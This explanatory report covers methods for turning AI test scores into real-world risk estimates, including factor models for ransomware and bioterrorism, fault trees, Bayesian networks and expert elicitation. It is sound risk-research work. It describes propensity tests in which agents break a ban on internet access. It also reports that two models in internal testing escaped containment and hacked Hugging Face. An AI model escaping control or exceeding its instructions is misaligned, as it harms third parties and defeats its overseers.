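# From AI test scores to estimates of real-world risk

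## Test scores, hazards and risk

Developers of advanced AI models, and government institutes that check their work, test new models for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make biological weapons. They also test for tendencies to deceive people or exceed instructions. The results are scores, such as the share of problems solved, the number of steps completed, or the percentage of runs in which a model broke a rule. A risk estimate instead gives the harm to expect in the real world, in deaths or dollars over a year, and a probability.

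*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a claim that would link test scores to risk. The claim is that if a model scores above a certain level on a certain test, one could be 90% confident that the expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year. The score alone can't support this claim, because someone also has to estimate who would use the model to do harm, how much it would help them, how often they would try and how much damage each success would do. Most of those numbers come from outside the test.

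### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers give it a task and help it succeed. The simplest form is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Cybench collects puzzles from hacking competitions, and a model's score is the percentage it solves. In an agent task, the model works with tools over many steps. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested models on a mock corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, and reported how far they got. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use that exercise as evidence in a model of cyber risk. They call it the best public proxy for multi-step hacking ability but warn that it does not directly estimate how often real criminals would succeed. One reason is that every run uses the same fixed way into the network, whereas a real attacker has to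 find one.

An uplift study measures the difference in performance between people who do a task with the AI and people who do it without. Murray and colleagues cite a hypothetical result from earlier work by Righetti and Halstead, in which AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. For example, 2 students in 100 might succeed without the AI and 12 in 100 with it. An uplift result is closer to risk than a benchmark score is, because it accounts for human error and for what the students could do by themselves. It does not measure how many such students would want to make a pathogen.

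A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has the choice. Testers might give an agent a job inside a closed network, leave a route to the internet open, forbid the agent to use it, and run the job 1,000 times. If the agent takes the route in 12 runs, the rate is 1.2% under those conditions. Estimating incidents per year also requires knowing how many such jobs the agent will do in real use and how closely real conditions resemble the test.

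Such behaviour has already caused harm outside deliberate tests of it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that in July 2026 two models OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) was testing internally escaped their closed environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. A capability evaluation can establish that a model is able to break into a company, while propensity tests examine whether it would do so unasked.

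### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers use the word hazard for something that can cause harm, and risk for how likely the harm is and how large. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page in an online textbook, shows risk as the overlap of three circles labelled hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The hazard is a dangerous phenomenon, substance or activity. Exposure is the people and property within its reach. Vulnerability is the features of a community or system that make it easy to damage. A river that floods an empty plain is a hazard with almost no risk. Building a town there creates risk, though the river has not changed, and building a levee then removes much of that risk.

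The same distinction applies to AI. A model that can find flaws in software is a hazard, and so is a model that tends to ignore limits. The risk depends on whether an attacker has such a model, which computers the attacker can reach, and how well their owners protect them. Murray and colleagues criticise the safety frameworks that AI companies have published for setting thresholds on capabilities, which "are only the source of risk". Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that found capability thresholds in 9 of 12 published company policies.

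Aviation regulators instead limit how often a disaster may happen, whatever part of the aeroplane causes it. Murray and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration, which requires that failures severe enough to prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

The difference also has practical consequences for AI companies. Google DeepMind's September 2025 cyber threshold is worded in terms of "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's April 2025 "High" threshold concerns what the model can do, such as automating an entire cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Anterola and colleagues note that the same model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

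There is still a good case for capability thresholds, because a developer can measure a capability before release, while harm depends on what other people do and shows up later. Following earlier work by Koessler and colleagues, Anterola and colleagues recommend estimating the expected harm first and using that estimate to set the capability threshold. That seems right, provided the estimate is good enough to move the threshold from where intuition would have put it.

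### Three questions and an average

The definition of risk that most of this work builds on comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. To ask about the risk of something, they argued, is to ask three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each possible course of events, or scenario, gets an answer to all three. The risk is the whole set of answers, which they wrote as a set of triplets:

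$$R = \{\langle s_i, \ell_i, x_i \rangle\}$$

Here $s_i$ is a scenario, $\ell_i$ its likelihood and $x_i$ its consequences. For AI a triplet might read: a criminal group uses a model to shut down a hospital chain's computers; 3% a year; $200 million. (The numbers are invented.)

Expected harm boils the set down to one figure. It is the average harm per year over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability, which here means multiplying likelihood by consequence in each scenario and adding up: $E[H] = \sum_i \ell_i x_i$. Two invented scenarios show how it works:

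- Scenario A: a 10% chance per year of a $100 million loss = $10 million a year.
- Scenario B: a 0.1% chance per year of a $10 billion loss = $10 million a year.

Someone who faces both scenarios has an expected harm of $20 million a year. This average is useful for comparing one model with another, or AI with other sources of loss, but unlike the triplets, it doesn't show how the two scenarios differ. Scenario A will probably happen within a decade or so, and a large company could pay for it. Scenario B will probably not happen in anyone's lifetime, but if it does, the loss may be more than any single company could pay. A government may well want to treat the two differently, so a careful estimate reports the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

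Answers to the second and third questions can also be given in words. Paté-Cornell, a specialist in engineering risk, separates quantitative risk analysis, which computes probabilities and consequences, from qualitative assessment, which usually produces adjectives such as "small". Murray and colleagues prefer numbers partly because numbers can turn out wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses the next year stay about the same, its makers know they have something to fix. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to check.

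What can happen is the hardest of the three questions to answer for AI. Nuclear engineers approach it with fault trees and event trees, both of which were used in the Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could produce it, while an event tree starts from one failure and branches forwards through everything that might follow. Both need a list of the ways things can go wrong. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, argue that engineers can specify and bound those ways for a reactor or an aircraft, but that nobody can yet do so for a general-purpose AI system working in an open-ended environment. An expected-harm figure for AI therefore includes only the harm from scenarios that someone thought of.

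### Why the same score can mean different risk

Suppose two models both solve 60% of the problems in the same hacking benchmark. The first is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters, while the second is available only to a few hundred vetted security firms. The hazard is about the same, as far as the benchmark measures it, but far more people can misuse the first model, and they can copy it, retrain it and remove its safety training.

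Anterola and colleagues capture this with a single multiplier, the exposure scalar. They set it at 1 for a model that the public can use through an API (a way for outside software to send requests to a model on the developer's computers). It is below 1 for restricted access and can be above 1 for open weights. With invented multipliers of 0.2 for the vetted firms and 3 for the download, a capability that leads to $100 million of AI-enabled harm a year through a public API would lead to $20 million through the vetted firms and $300 million through the download, a fifteenfold gap between models with identical scores. The evidence for the multipliers is poor. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrative assumptions, and say that the effect of release conditions has the weakest support of anything in their model.

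Two models with the same level of access can pose different risks because their safeguards differ. Two companies may both sell a public API, but one may have filters and account bans that work while the other has filters that a patient user can get around in an afternoon. Capability evaluations often don't measure this difference, because testers try to remove or bypass a model's refusals before testing what it can do.

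Risk also depends on who uses the model. A model that explains how to carry out a routine intrusion gives little help to an intelligence agency's hacking unit but perhaps a great deal to a beginner. Defences also affect risk, and they change over time. If defenders use similar models to find and repair a certain class of software flaw, a model that finds such flaws will be less dangerous two years after its release than in its first month, even though its score on the old benchmark is the same.

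Scores on single tests can also mislead because capabilities combine. Murray and colleagues describe a capability that causes no concern by itself but becomes worrying once the model has another one or gains a new tool. For much the same reason, Jackson and colleagues treat the whole AI system, including its tools and interfaces, as the thing to assess, rather than the model alone.

### Who asks for risk estimates

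Lawmakers now want more than test scores. In the European Union, developers can comply with the AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories commit to evaluate their most advanced models, model each systemic risk (broadly, a large-scale risk specific to such models) and estimate the probability and severity of the harm. They must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods, which the chapter does not name, and may give the estimate as a number, a range or a word such as "moderate". Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art is. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, instead sets a threshold for the size of the harm. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially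 contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's or user's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess such risks and summarize the results for each new model. The definition contains no probability and no yearly total, so Scenario B above is large enough to qualify and Scenario A is not, although their expected harm is the same. Anterola and colleagues report the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds in New York's RAISE Act, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) counts Illinois too among the states that have followed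 California's approach. The Hugging Face break-in triggered none of the California act's disclosure rules, Constantin reports, and in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to close this gap by extending the act to models still in training or evaluation.

### The chain from a score to expected harm

To get from a test result to a figure for expected harm, an estimator has to supply or check each of these links:

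1. A scenario (a particular attacker, target and method) and the factors that multiply together to give its yearly harm.
2. The attacker's gain: how far a model with a given score raises that attacker's chance of success, speed or reach.
3. The bottlenecks, steps in the attack that stay hard even with the model's help and so limit the whole.
4. The baseline, or the harm to expect without the model, which the estimator subtracts to find what the model adds.
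5. The number of attackers who try, and how often each of them tries in a year.
6. The share of a model's users who misuse it, which can be tiny and still matter when the users number in the hundreds of millions.
7. The damage that one successful attack does, including the rare attack that does far more than the others.
8. Judgements from experts and forecasters, for every quantity above that nobody has measured.
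9. The uncertainty in each number, carried through to the final figure, and a check of that figure against real events.
10. A separate path for loss of control, where the AI system itself takes the attacker's place and propensity results do some of the work that evidence about human intentions does elsewhere.
11. A comparison with the methods that analysts of terrorism, natural catastrophes and insurance losses already use for rare, large harms.
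12. The reliability of the test score from which the calculation began.

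## Splitting expected harm into factors

An expert asked how much damage criminals will do next year with a certain AI model can do little more than guess. The expert has a better chance with narrower questions, such as how many ransomware gangs exist, how often one of them attacks and what a victim usually loses. Risk modellers therefore break expected harm into factors that someone can estimate separately, and multiply them. For a single scenario, Murray and colleagues use three:

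$$\text{expected harm per year} = f \times p \times h$$

Here $f$ is the number of attempts per year, $p$ is the probability that an attempt completes every step needed to cause harm, and $h$ is the harm done by a successful attempt. In Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, $f \times p$ is the likelihood and $h$ is the consequences.

For deliberate misuse, Murray's team splits $f$ again, into the number of attackers and the attempts that each makes in a year. AI can change either one, by tempting more people to attack or by letting each attacker work faster. Here is an invented example for ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays:

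- 200 gangs × 5 attempts each = 1,000 attempts a year
- Four steps, with success rates of 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 2%
- 1,000 attempts × 2% = 20 successful attacks
- 20 attacks × $3 million = $60 million a year

Suppose an AI model lets each gang make 8 attempts instead of 5, and raises the success rate of the last step from 20% to 30%. Each change looks small, but together they raise the expected harm to 1,600 × 3% × $3 million = $144 million, 2.4 times as much as before. Errors multiply in the same way. If there are only 20 gangs, the final figure is ten times too high, even if the other estimates are right.

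### SaferAI's six steps

Murray's team at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, has turned this equation into a six-step procedure. The modellers first choose scenarios, each a combination of an attacker, a target and a method. For cyberattacks, they rank attackers on a five-level scale from RAND, a US research organisation. The scale runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Combining it with lists of targets and methods gives 560 possible scenarios, far too many to model. The modellers drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence sites, favour kinds of attack that have been common, and check that the remaining scenarios cover the main ways AI could help attackers.

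The second step is to break each scenario into parameters: attackers, attempts, the steps of the attack, and damage. It is hard to know how finely to divide the steps. A narrow step is easier to estimate and to match to a benchmark. But experts who estimate the chance that "the attacker gets into the network" can use everything they know about intrusions. If they estimate six sub-steps instead, each expert may picture a different intrusion, and multiplying their answers then gives the probability of an attack that none of them had in mind. SaferAI's modellers therefore stop dividing a step when data exist for its outcome but not for what happens inside it. They also leave out steps the attack doesn't need, because every extra factor below 1 lowers the product.

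Next, the team estimates each parameter for attackers who make little or no use of AI, relying mostly on past rates and case studies. A domain expert reviews these baseline figures. To test this review, the team sent one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert and three false figures.

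The fourth step ties the parameters to risk indicators. SaferAI mostly uses benchmarks because they are cheap to run on every new model, whereas an uplift study is expensive and its results apply to a model that will soon be out of date. A suitable benchmark has tasks that resemble the step in question and is hard enough that the best models still score well below the maximum. If they score near the maximum, the benchmark can't be used to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, a problem that Jackson and colleagues report is growing.

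In the fifth step, experts estimate the uplift. The modellers pick about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask the experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at something like writing a certain piece of malware if the group used a model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They then draw a curve through the answers to estimate the likelihood for models that fall between those tasks. The experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model, so SaferAI has also tried using language models as estimators.

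Finally, a computer draws a value for every parameter from its range, calculates the yearly harm, and repeats this many times. From the resulting spread of possible harms, the modellers can make estimates such as "a 10% chance of more than $1 billion". If attacks become more likely to succeed, more people will probably attempt them. Murray and colleagues expect this link, but the calculation leaves it out.

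### A six-factor model worked by hand

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied the same idea to one scenario and published the inputs, so anyone can redo the multiplication. The report comes from GovAI, a non-profit research organisation. In the scenario, a single person or a group of at most five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately starts an epidemic. An epidemic here means more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The model has six factors:

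$$\text{deaths per year} = \Big(\sum_g A_g \, L_g \, O_g \, R_g\Big) \times E \times D$$

The index $g$ runs over three groups of people: those with a PhD in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else. For each group, $A$ is the number of people who have the money to make an attempt. $L$ is the share of them who could make a virus in a working laboratory, and $O$ is the share of those who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police. $R$ is the share who would try in a given year. $E$ is the probability that a release grows into an epidemic, and $D$ is the number of deaths if it does.

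Righetti compares a baseline with a future scenario in which AI systems have passed two tests. The first is the hypothetical uplift trial from the previous section, in which laboratory success among STEM graduates rises by 10 percentage points. In the second, judges with a national security background rate the attack plans that people make with AI help as satisfactory. The scenario assumes no new safeguards. The table gives the inputs from the summary of Righetti's report, with an arrow where the AI scenario changes a value. The last row is the product of the four rows above it.

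| Factor | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means ($A$) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory ($L$) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past the other obstacles ($O$) | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year, per million ($R$) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0020 → 0.0436 | 0.0007 → 0.0132 |

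For biology PhDs in the baseline, the sum is 150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.3 per million, or 0.006 attacks a year, which is one in about 170 years. The three groups together come to 0.0087 attacks a year. Righetti puts $E$ at 20%, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.17%. With the AI inputs, the groups come to 0.069 attacks a year and the chance of an epidemic is 1.4%. (At rates this low, the expected number of attacks in a year is almost the same as the probability of at least one. For ransomware, with many attacks a year, it is not.)

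Biology PhDs make up less than 0.1% of the people counted, but they account for 70% of the expected attacks in the baseline. In the AI scenario, their share falls to about 18%, while STEM graduates account for 63%. The AI doubles the number of capable PhDs but multiplies the number of capable STEM graduates by eleven, and there are over a hundred times as many STEM graduates as biology PhDs.

Only one of the changed inputs, the rise in the graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%, comes directly from the imagined trial. Changing that number alone raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.17% to 0.57%. Righetti then assumes that an AI able to do this for graduates would also double the PhDs' success rate and multiply the others' by ten. Righetti also assumes that the share of graduates and others who try would double, because people are readier to attempt something they expect to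 work. These assumptions are plausible, but they account for about two-thirds of the total increase, and the trial would not test any of them.

The two tests may not affect the factors one would expect. For example, $O$ is the same in both scenarios, even though better attack plans should raise it. Righetti had already set $O$ high, arguing that anyone who succeeds in the laboratory is unusually able. That argument weakens once AI lets less able people succeed there too, and the report treats this effect and the effect of better plans as roughly cancelling out. In another scenario, AI also helps to identify more dangerous viruses, which changes $E$ and $D$ but not $A$, $L$, $O$ or $R$.

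### Why the published figures are lower

One row of the table needed correcting. Righetti labels the operational row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but this is almost certainly a slip for the share who succeed. As labelled, the row would mean that 67% of the biology PhDs fail and that graduates evade the obstacles more often than PhDs. But in the section on this factor, Righetti lists nearly the same numbers (65%, 26% and 26%) as success rates, and explains that PhDs do better because they have more believable reasons for what they are doing. Using the row as labelled would also give 2.4% a year for the AI scenario, more than twice the published result.

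The published results are 0.15% a year for the baseline and 1.05% for the AI scenario, while multiplying the factors by hand gives 0.17% and 1.4%. Most of the gap comes from the operational success of graduates and others, which is 33% in the summary but 26% in the detailed results tables. Using 26% gives 0.16% and 1.1%, close to the published figures. The text gives a third value, an estimate for novices adjusted up to 50%, which would raise the AI scenario to 2.0%. None of these discrepancies would change a policy, but they show how much one uncertain factor can affect the result.

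The gap is wider for deaths. Righetti sets $D$ at 2.5 million, so multiplying the factors gives about 4,300 deaths a year in the baseline and 34,000 in the AI scenario. The published figures are 2,000 and 14,000. They come from Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each factor at random from a range, and 2,000 is the median, meaning half of the simulated results fall below it. The range for $D$ runs from 100,000 to 10 million deaths. Its middle is 1 million on a logarithmic scale, where 100,000 is as far below 1 million as 10 million is above it. A bell curve drawn on that scale has an average of about 2.7 million, because a few very large epidemics raise it. A 0.15% chance times 1 million deaths is 1,500, fairly near the published 2,000.

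The report presents its figures as expected deaths, but they are medians, and for skewed ranges like these the average is higher. The point values suggest that the average is at least twice as high, and it is probably higher still because the values for intent also sit in the middle of very wide ranges. Someone comparing this risk with, say, a budget for pandemic prevention would want the average. The difference is small beside the 90% intervals, which run from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year in the baseline and from about 1,200 to 305,000 in the AI scenario. Righetti values each life at $8.75 million, a figure taken from US government practice, and so converts the 12,000 added deaths into roughly $100 billion a year. Eleven outside reviewers arrived at broadly similar medians.

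### Trees

A plain product describes a single route on which every step has to work. Attackers usually have more than one way in, and fault trees can represent this. Where all of several events must happen, the tree joins them with an AND gate and multiplies their probabilities. Where any one of them is enough, it uses an OR gate, which works out the chance that they don't all fail:

$$P = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

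If a stolen password gets an attacker into a network 30% of the time and a software flaw does so 20% of the time, then an attacker who tries both gets in with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. Adding the two numbers would give 50%, which double-counts the cases where both would have worked.

The formula holds only if the routes are independent. Suppose two routes each have their own first step, with a 40% chance of success, and share a last step with a 50% chance. Each route works 20% of the time, and the OR gate gives a 36% chance that at least one works. But if the shared step fails, both routes fail, so it should be counted only once. The correct chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 32%. Murray and colleagues handle shared steps this way.

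Event trees are useful for modelling what happens after the break-in, when the harm depends on what the defenders do. In one branch, the defenders might catch the intrusion within a day, with almost no loss, while in another they miss it, the backups fail and the loss is $50 million. Multiplying the probability of each end point by its harm and adding the results gives the average harm per intrusion.

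Both kinds of tree assign zero probability to any route that nobody drew. Engineers can allow for this with a leak term, a small probability that the event happens in some way the tree does not include. With a 10% leak, the 44% above becomes 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, and acknowledge that they have not included every path to success. Nobody has a good way to estimate a leak term for AI, but it is certainly above zero.

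### Bayesian networks

Steps can also depend on each other because they share a common cause. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 80% of the time, while the other half succeed 20% of the time. The average success rate per step is 50%, and multiplying that over five steps gives 3%. But the skilled attackers get through all five steps 33% of the time and the unskilled ones almost never do, so the true overall rate is 16%, about five times as high.

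A Bayesian network solves this problem by including skill as a variable. The network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Skill would point to all five steps. Sorting people into groups is a simple version of this approach. If Righetti had used one average rate of intent for all 220 million people, the baseline would have been 0.0018 attacks a year instead of 0.0087, because the model treats the people most able to carry out such an attack as the most likely to try.

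AI can raise the success rates of several steps at once. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Most current risk models still treat their parameters as independent. Accounting for dependence requires evidence about each pair of parameters that might be related, and there are 10 pairs in a risk model with 5 parameters and 45 in one with 10.

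SaferAI combines its estimates in a Bayesian network that contains small trees. Jackson and others had earlier proposed using Bayesian networks for a different purpose, to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat has crossed a threshold set by policy. Their network, summarised in a workshop paper, has variables for the conditions that determine whether the threat crosses the threshold, including defensive measures, rather than for the steps of a particular attack. The resulting probability could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. As new test results or incidents come in, analysts can update the relevant variables and the rest of the network adjusts.

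The method has two structural limits. Its arrows can't form a loop, although attack and defence influence each other. Successful attacks lead companies to repair their systems, which makes attackers less successful and leads them to change their methods. Modellers can work around this by copying the variables for each month, but each copy needs its own numbers. The tables also grow exponentially with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable with 3 yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 8 combinations. With 10 causes it needs 1,024, far more than a panel of experts could sensibly estimate. As alternatives, Jackson and colleagues discuss keeping the structure fixed and rebuilding it often, or simulating attackers and defenders as separate agents that react to each other.

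### Risk levels in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) avoid precise probabilities altogether. In their adaptation of probabilistic risk assessment to AI, as Murray and colleagues describe it, an assessor places each scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, and a matrix turns the pair into one of ten risk levels. Severity runs from marginal to globally catastrophic. The bands are wide, spanning orders of magnitude, and the likelihood comes from a product of three terms:

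$$P(\text{scenario}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misused} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misused})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the second term is the chance of misuse if the capability exists. The method's main strength is its search for hazards. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and trace how each might lead to harm. They also work backwards from the kinds of harm. This should find dangers that a list of familiar attacks would miss, although Murray and colleagues think the number of scenarios it produces could be overwhelming.

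Wide bands reflect how little anyone knows, but they hide changes that matter. With a band from 0.1% to 1% a year, the GovAI baseline (0.17%) and the version that changes only the graduates' success rate (0.57%) would get the same rating, although one risk is more than three times the other. The formula also has no term for the number of attempts. For a model with hundreds of millions of users, the chance that somebody misuses it is close to 1, so the second term is nearly the same whether there are ten cases of misuse or ten thousand.

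### Adding scenarios together

Each of these methods estimates expected harm for one scenario or a limited set of them, whereas a regulator would like an estimate for everything a model might cause. Adding up the expected harms of the scenarios gives that total, even when the scenarios influence one another, but only if the list covers every harm and counts each one once, which is not easy to ensure.

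If the list of scenarios is incomplete, the total is too low, because a missing scenario counts as zero. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop concluded that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds. Lower bounds are still useful for identifying the largest known danger or comparing two safeguards, but they are a poor basis for declaring a model safe. Righetti likewise suggests treating the bioterrorism estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI of that ability, because the estimate leaves out states and larger groups.

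Adding estimates for overlapping scenarios makes the total too high. Suppose one team estimates $40 million a year from criminal gangs attacking hospitals, and another estimates $70 million from ransomware in health care and schools. If $30 million of the second figure is also in the first, the combined total is $80 million, not $110 million. Estimates can also overlap in a less obvious way, when two teams each assume that the same gangs spend the whole year on their scenario. A gang busy with hospitals has less time for banks, so adding the two estimates counts its working hours twice.

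The same total can contain both errors. If attacks on water companies cost another $50 million and nobody modelled them, the true figure in this example is $130 million. The naive sum of $110 million is then too low despite the double counting, and a reader can't tell from the sum alone which error is larger.

Murray and colleagues say they gave up breadth for depth, and do not offer a total. To set limits, they suggest working out how a modelled scenario relates to the wider category it represents, and scaling the limit to match. For example, if past losses show that one kind of attack causes a quarter of all cybercrime damage, it might get a quarter of the permitted harm. This assumes AI will increase the other three-quarters in the same proportion. Attacks that only AI makes possible have no past losses, so they would get no share of the limit.

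## From a test score to what an attacker gains

Each of these models needs a number for how much AI changes each factor. Righetti started from an imagined trial result. SaferAI asks experts how much an AI model with a given benchmark score would help a particular kind of attacker. Other researchers measure the gain directly with uplift studies.

### Turning a score into a probability

SaferAI's experts estimate an attacker's chance of completing one step with the help of a model at a given benchmark level. SaferAI writes this chance as

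$$P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

where $s_i$ is success at the step, $s_{i-1}$ is success at the step before it, and $B$ is the AI model's level on the benchmark. Dividing the success rate of the whole attack with AI by the rate without it gives the uplift as a ratio. The experts also have to allow for the fact that attackers who got through the earlier steps tend to be skilled.

If AI changes only one step, the expected harm rises by the same ratio as that step's probability of success. Raising the probability from 25% to 35% multiplies the harm by 1.4, whatever the other factors are. The same ten-point increase matters much less on an easy step, where going from 85% to 95% multiplies the harm by only 1.12. SaferAI therefore doesn't ask experts to re-estimate steps that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time.

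### The Cybench pilot

SaferAI first tried this on a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large US company, gets in and installs malware, then moves through the network to steal or extort money. They asked experts only about the malware step. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

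The team chose five Cybench tasks and ranked them by how long the fastest human team had taken to solve them, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, the experts had 15 minutes to estimate the group's chance of success if that was the hardest task the AI could solve, discuss their answers and revise them. They estimated a 30–35% chance with the models of the time, such as GPT-4o and o1, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks. If nothing else changed, the expected harm would be 1.2 to 1.4 times the baseline in the first case and 1.6 to 2.6 times in the second.

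Much of the spread came from a split between two discussion groups. On a task that had taken humans 244 minutes, the three experts who answered in one group settled on 55–60%, while the two in the other both chose 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so an AI this capable would help them a lot. The second thought that hacking puzzles are tidy and isolated, whereas real malware has to work in a messy environment, and that few criminals know how to use AI well. Both groups had the same test result, so a more precise score would not have resolved their disagreement. Murray's team concludes that building more puzzles of this kind won't help, and recommends tests closer to the real task.

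Solving time was also an imperfect measure of danger. One expert gave a lower probability for a 123-minute task (40%) than for a 42-minute one (45%), because the longer task seemed more tedious than creative. Other experts asked whether the AI could solve a task reliably or only once, and how good the victim's defences were. Some felt pushed to raise their estimates each time, since the tasks came in order of difficulty. Only seven experts answered every question, and the team discarded answers from two who had misunderstood the question. The pilot is therefore better evidence of why experts disagree than of the true probability.

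### Nine cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to nine complete scenarios, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. It keeps the same four factors (attackers, attempts, success rate and damage) and takes the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. It also adds a second benchmark, BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid outsiders to report.

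The team tied each factor to one of the two benchmarks. For ransomware attacks on small companies, it used BountyBench for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and breaking in. It used Cybench for moving through the network, encrypting files and causing damage. Some of the matches are poor, and the team says the size of the ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

Converting a score into a level is also rough. BountyBench has no official difficulty ranking, so the team ranked its 47 tasks with the help of a language model. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had found the flaws in five tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding rank 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. In fact, it had solved two of those 14 and three much harder ones. The estimators were therefore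 judging an AI that was more reliable than the real Codex on easy tasks and weaker on hard ones.

For the small-company ransomware model, the team's baseline was 10 criminal groups × 200 attempts × a 6.4% success rate × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the factors in this model. For the other eight models, the team used a language model to simulate experts. The table shows the simulated estimates for an attacker with the best AI of October 2025, which solved 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks.

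| Scenario | Attacker | Expected harm | What changed most clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | One amateur | Up, by the most | Many more attacks, higher success rate |
| Data theft with bought passwords | One to three people | Up | Many more attacks, no gain in success rate |
| Stealing logins to sell | One to three people | Up | Higher success rate |
| Knocking a bank's website offline | Group of about ten | Up | Higher success rate |
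| Ransomware, small company | Group of about ten | Up | More attackers, higher success rate |
| Ransomware, large company | Group of about ten | Down | Higher success rate, but a lower ransom |
| Sabotage, small power company | State-level hackers | Up | Higher success rate |
| Sabotage, large power company | State-level hackers | Up | Higher success rate |
| Espionage on a weapons maker | Top unit of a leading state | Down | All four factors lower |

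To divide the credit between factors, Murray and colleagues take the logarithm of each factor's multiplier. In the invented ransomware example from the previous section, AI multiplied attempts by 1.6 and the success rate by 1.5. The logarithms are 0.47 and 0.41, so attempts get 54% of the credit and success 46%. In the nine real models, no factor was consistently the most important. The number of attempts per attacker was never the most important, partly because the simulated experts expected that criminals who attacked more often would run into limits on their infrastructure and attract the police.

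The estimates rose further when the team imagined an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, partly because it expected such an AI to help with difficult exploits that current models couldn't manage. In the small-company ransomware model, the most common simulated result rose from $103 million a year with the best AI of October 2025 (90% interval $9 million to $1.7 billion) to $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion). The similarity between the $103 million and the $102 million baseline doesn't show that the AI adds nothing, because the baseline was calculated by multiplying best guesses by hand, and the most common value of a lopsided distribution is well below its average. The human experts expected much larger increases in this scenario, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

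The two falls in expected harm are partly an artefact of the ranges the simulated experts gave. The experts did argue that current AI tools might hinder skilled hackers. But their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which can lower the average even when the best guess rises. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team calculates the average as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose the baseline best guess is 20 groups, with a range from 10 to 120, which gives an average of 35. If the AI estimate is 22 groups, with a range from 15 to 40, the average falls to about 24.

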